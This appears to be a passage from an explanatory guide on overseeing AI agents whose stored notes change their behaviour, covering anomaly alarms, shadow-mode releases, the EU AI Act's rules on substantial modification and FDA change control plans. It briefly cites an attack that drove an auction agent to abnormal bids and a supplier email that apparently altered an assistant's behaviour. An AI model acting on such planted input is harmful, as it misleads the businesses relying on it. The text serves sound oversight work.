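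Alarms can also track behaviour that needs no score, such as the number of outside recipients or the size of attachments. These alarms work within seconds but detect only unusual behaviour. *A Survey on AgentOps* describes a simulated auction in which an attack on one buyer led to abnormally high bids and the auction collapsed. A limit on bids could catch that. The supplier email had an ordinary attachment and went to a regular business contact, so an alarm would have needed a specific rule about prices to catch it.

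### Releasing a change gradually

Before releasing a new version, the vendor can run it in what AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* calls "production-shadow mode". The new version receives real requests alongside the old one, but only testers see its results, so they can find faults that occur with real requests before they affect users. The vendor can then limit the harm from the release by starting with a few users.

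A shadow version can't send emails, so it gets no replies to learn from. If it starts with empty notes, the test also won't reveal conflicts between the new model and the notes that customers' assistants have stored. The vendor should therefore load copies of those notes into the shadow version, with the customers' consent.

After the shadow test, the vendor might release the new version to 100 of its 10,000 customers for two weeks. If a fault affects one customer in 1,000, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the 100 has it. If the two weeks fall in the middle of the month, it is possible that none of them will ask for a monthly summary. A longer trial would help, but it would delay useful repairs for everyone else.

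A shared skill can go through the same stages, but the manager's private notes can't because she is their only user. The nearest equivalent is to apply a new rule only to drafts for the first few months, which would have given her a chance to see the customer table before the supplier did.

### When a memory write changes the product under EU law

Product law is usually written for manufacturers that have a product assessed and then sell it in that form. The EU AI Act allows for systems that change, but its detailed duties apply mainly to high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. An assistant that emails sales summaries is normally not high-risk.

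Suppose instead that the vendor sells an assistant for screening job applications. Before the sale, the vendor has to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. Article 3(23) of the Act defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that meets two conditions:

- The provider, here the vendor, did not foresee or plan the change in the initial assessment.
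- The change affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. But for systems that continue to learn after sale, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider predetermined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

A note such as "Put the applicant's languages at the top of the summary" is probably not a substantial modification, even if nobody planned it, because it affects neither compliance nor purpose. The question is harder if a recruiter complains that an applicant has been out of work too long and the assistant stores the rule "Rank applicants with career gaps lower". That rule could disadvantage women who have taken time off to raise children, so it may well affect compliance.

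It is unsettled whether the exception covers this note. The Act doesn't limit "learning" to changes in weights, and Recital 128, part of its explanatory preamble, describes systems "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits an agent that writes notes. However, the exception requires the provider to determine the change in advance. The vendor can describe how the memory works, but it can't list the notes the agent will write in response to recruiters' remarks.

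A sensible reading of the exception is that the vendor has to set limits on changes and show that the system stays within them. For example, the vendor could document that notes may change the layout of a summary but not the criteria for ranking, and enforce this in the harness. The career-gap rule would then fall outside the planned changes. This reading fits the text, since the exception covers changes to the system "and its performance". Other readings are possible but less sensible. The exception would cover almost any note, including the career-gap rule, if the vendor only had to describe the memory mechanism, and almost none if it had to describe each change.

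For most listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, so it would be the first to decide whether its plan covers a note. An authority might later disagree. It is also unclear who is responsible for a note the plan doesn't cover. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, but a recruiter who makes a remark about one applicant probably does not intend to modify a product.

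Memory writes fall more clearly under the Act's monitoring rules. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime and to check that the system still complies. A note that changes how the system ranks applicants affects that performance, whether or not the note counts as a substantial modification. Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, which is a strong reason to log memory writes. Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later ones.

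These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. Article 96 requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and these could settle how specific a provider's plan has to be.

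### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, allows the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one.

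The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices, which it first finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

1. The description of modifications specifies what will change.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, and what results the change must achieve.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect.

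The guidance covers automatic changes as well as manual ones. It also allows for changes that differ between hospitals or patients, so a note in one hospital's copy of an agent could qualify. But the manufacturer should describe each change specifically enough to verify and validate it. A plan to "learn from doctors' feedback" would be too vague.

A radiologist might tell an X-ray triage agent that simple wrist fractures don't belong at the top of the urgency list, and the agent might store a rule to move them down. A plan could permit such adjustments within fixed limits, provided that the agent first passes a test on a reference set of images and still places nearly all dangerous injuries at the top. The manufacturer would need an update gate to hold each new rule until the agent passes. A free-text rule that took effect immediately would be hard to fit into any plan, because nobody could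 have tested it beforehand.

The guidance mostly covers changes to models and doesn't specify when a stored note counts as a change to the device. A manufacturer could argue that the radiologist's preference is a user setting, like screen brightness. That argument is plausible for a note about report layout, but much weaker for one that determines how long an injured patient waits.
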